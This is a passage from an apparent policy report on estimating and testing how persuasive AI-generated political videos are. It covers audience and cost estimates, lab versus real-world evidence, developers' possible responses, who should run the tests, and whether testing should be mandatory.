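| Share whose position changes | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Share still changed after a month | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People still changed | 4,000 | 1,200 | 80 |

When people choose whether to watch, the estimate for the same film falls from 4,000 people to 1,200 or 80. Choice may also change who watches. If many viewers already want more apartments, fewer of them can switch, and a rate of 4% instead of 8% would reduce the 1,200 to 600. Self-selection could also strengthen the effect. Baum and colleagues found signs that effects lasted longer among people who prefer partisan news, although those estimates were imprecise.

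Kalla's field experiment suggests a larger reduction. Stealth persuasion in everyday use had about one twenty-first of the effect of an assigned conversation, and applying that ratio would reduce the estimate of 4,000 people to about 190.

The uncertainties multiply too. If between 10% and 50% of residents watch, between 4% and 12% of viewers switch, and between 15% and 55% of the switches last, the number of lasting switches could be anywhere from 60 to 3,300. The estimate is still useful for finding which assumption matters most and for comparing two ways of releasing a model.

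### Laboratory effects and real influence

Sceptics expect AI persuasion to fail because too few people will watch. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign for the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters who received texts from an AI chatbot replied. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Both rates probably underestimate the share of people who would watch a clip that plays automatically.

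People also dislike the idea of AI campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. On 7-point scales, they rated contact through an AI chatbot nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than contact through a human, and judged the organisation behind it about 0.5 points more harshly. But they were no less willing to take part, so a campaign that uses AI might lose some goodwill and still keep its audience. People who don't realise that a film is AI-generated have no reason to react this way.

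Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against an enormous effect but little evidence against a modest one, because a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point shift, and some of the AI advertisements probably replaced conventional ones that would have worked about as well.

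A small change across a population can come from a strong message that few people saw. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, estimates that if a blaming style reached everyone, it persuaded 0.94% of them. If it reached only one person in ten, the estimate rises to about 9.45% of those it reached.

Experiments may understate what a determined campaign could do, because ethical rules stop researchers from testing the lies a dishonest campaign would use (Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects, and places current AI persuasion somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

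### When small effects add up

Small effects could still matter because AI-generated content can be produced in volume, personalised and repeated. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A campaign that can post 500 films has more chances for one to become popular.

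Whether cheap production matters depends on the size of the audience. Suppose a generated film costs $500, a film made by a crew costs $20,000, and offering either one to a resident costs 50 cents. The feed estimate implies that 1.2% of the residents offered the film will still support the proposal a month later because of it.

| People offered the film | Cost per lasting switch, generated film | Cost per lasting switch, film crew |
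|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $63 | $875 |
| 100,000 | $42 | $58 |
| 10 million | $42 | $42 |

These prices are invented, but the pattern holds whenever reaching a large audience costs much more than making the film. Generating a film saves a national campaign almost nothing, but it lets a neighbourhood group make one it couldn't afford before. That may be good for local democracy, since developers and homeowners' associations could often already pay for a crew.

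A national campaign could instead make a different film for each of 5,000 neighbourhoods. At $500 per film, the campaign's cost per switch would rise from $42 to $63, so the tailored films would have to be 50% more persuasive to be worth making. If editing an existing film cost only $50, a 5% improvement would be enough. The evidence that tailoring achieves this is mixed. Tailoring made messages very little more persuasive in the chatbot experiments published in *Science*. Scientific American describes studies with more than 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to viewers' personalities led to 50% more purchases, but selling someone a product is easier than changing their politics.

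There is even less evidence on the effect of repeated exposure. Baum and colleagues tried to compare one partisan article with two, but their confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They concluded that an adequate experiment would need an unrealistic number of people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study of 845 people in which repeated climate messages increased support for climate action among those who trusted scientific authority and reduced it among those who didn't. A developer shouldn't assume that ten films have ten times the effect of one, or only the same effect.

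### What a developer can do with the result

Delaying a release is one possible response, but it helps only if the developer uses the time to fix or measure something. The developer can tailor the response more closely when the finding is more specific.

| Finding | Possible response | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers believe altered speeches by real people | Withhold speech editing | Users can edit the sound with other software |
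| Only professionals with many attempts make very persuasive films | Release to a limited group, with a cap on films per account | Campaigns can open more accounts |
| A label corrects false beliefs but leaves attitudes unchanged | Use the label, but don't count it as a remedy for persuasion | Copies can lose the label |
| Some viewers remain distressed the next day | Set age limits and content warnings | Viewers may meet the film on another site |
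| The upper bound is above the limit | Delay the release and test more films | Competitors may release similar models |

The developer can also change the model. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A video model could similarly refuse to invent evictions in films presented as news, but it would need to recognise when a user was making fiction.

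Monitoring after release can answer the question that laboratory tests leave open. A video platform could withhold AI-generated political films from a small random share of users who had agreed to take part in research, then survey them and a comparison group. To detect a half-point difference, it would need about 14,000 people per group under the assumptions of the previous section. A study of that size is expensive for a university but manageable for a large platform, and it would measure real viewing rather than estimate it. The platform would need to recognise the films, which is another reason to keep watermarks.

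### Who should run the test

The developer can start testing earliest, because it already has the unreleased model, the unfiltered version and the record of blocked prompts. It also has the strongest interest in finding that the model is harmless. A contracted evaluator has less of a stake in the launch but may want the developer's business again. It needs the exact version the public will get, the unfiltered version, enough computing time to make many films, and a contract that lets it publish unfavorable results.

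A public institute needs the same access, through a voluntary agreement or a law. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the experience to run such tests, and its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years. An institute could also show the same human-made films alongside every company's generated ones, which would make results comparable across companies. However, people may reasonably object to a government body deciding which political films to test on citizens.

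Dividing the work would avoid some of these problems. The developer could generate the films, while an outside body chooses the topics and the prompt writers, recruits viewers and analyses their answers.

Testers should measure attitudes rather than ask people how persuasive a film seems. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings, which rarely match actual persuasion. The published report should include the test plan, the number of films and viewers, the comparison films, the average effect with its upper bound, how much the effect varied across films and across viewers, and any limit the developer set in advance. It can leave out the most persuasive films themselves.

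### Should testing be mandatory?

For large companies, cost is a weak objection to a rule of this kind, though it is the most common one. A test with 50 generated films and three groups of 1,370 viewers, at about $4 per viewer, would cost roughly $16,000 in payments to participants. Staff, human-made comparison films and follow-up surveys would add to that, and headset tests would cost much more. A small company might struggle to pay, so a law could exempt developers below a certain size or let a public institute pay. Time is a bigger problem, because a two-month follow-up is long in an industry that releases models every few months. The developer could begin a limited release after the immediate results and finish the follow-up during that release.

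The free expression objection is much stronger. Most persuasive films are lawful speech, and a government that can stop a tool for changing too many minds could use that power against its opponents. Even choosing the test topics gives officials some influence. A law could reduce this danger by requiring developers to test films on both sides of each issue and publish the results, without requiring any particular score. Regulators would then act only on narrower findings, such as lasting distress or false beliefs about real people. Compulsory publication interferes with speech far less than a cap on persuasion would, though some critics would still object to it.

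Release decisions are hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove filters and labels. Keeping a model small does little to limit how persuasive its text is. *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* quotes Hackenburg as saying that the team matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness with a model trained on a laptop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found small models competitive at persuasion, though its "voters" were AI models, not people.

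If an open video model is as persuasive as a closed one, restricting only the closed one will send campaigners to the open one and protect few viewers. But the rule could apply before a developer publishes the weights, when testing can still affect whether to release them. For models that are already public, an institute can run the test without anyone's permission, and platforms and election officials would learn from the results what they are likely to face.
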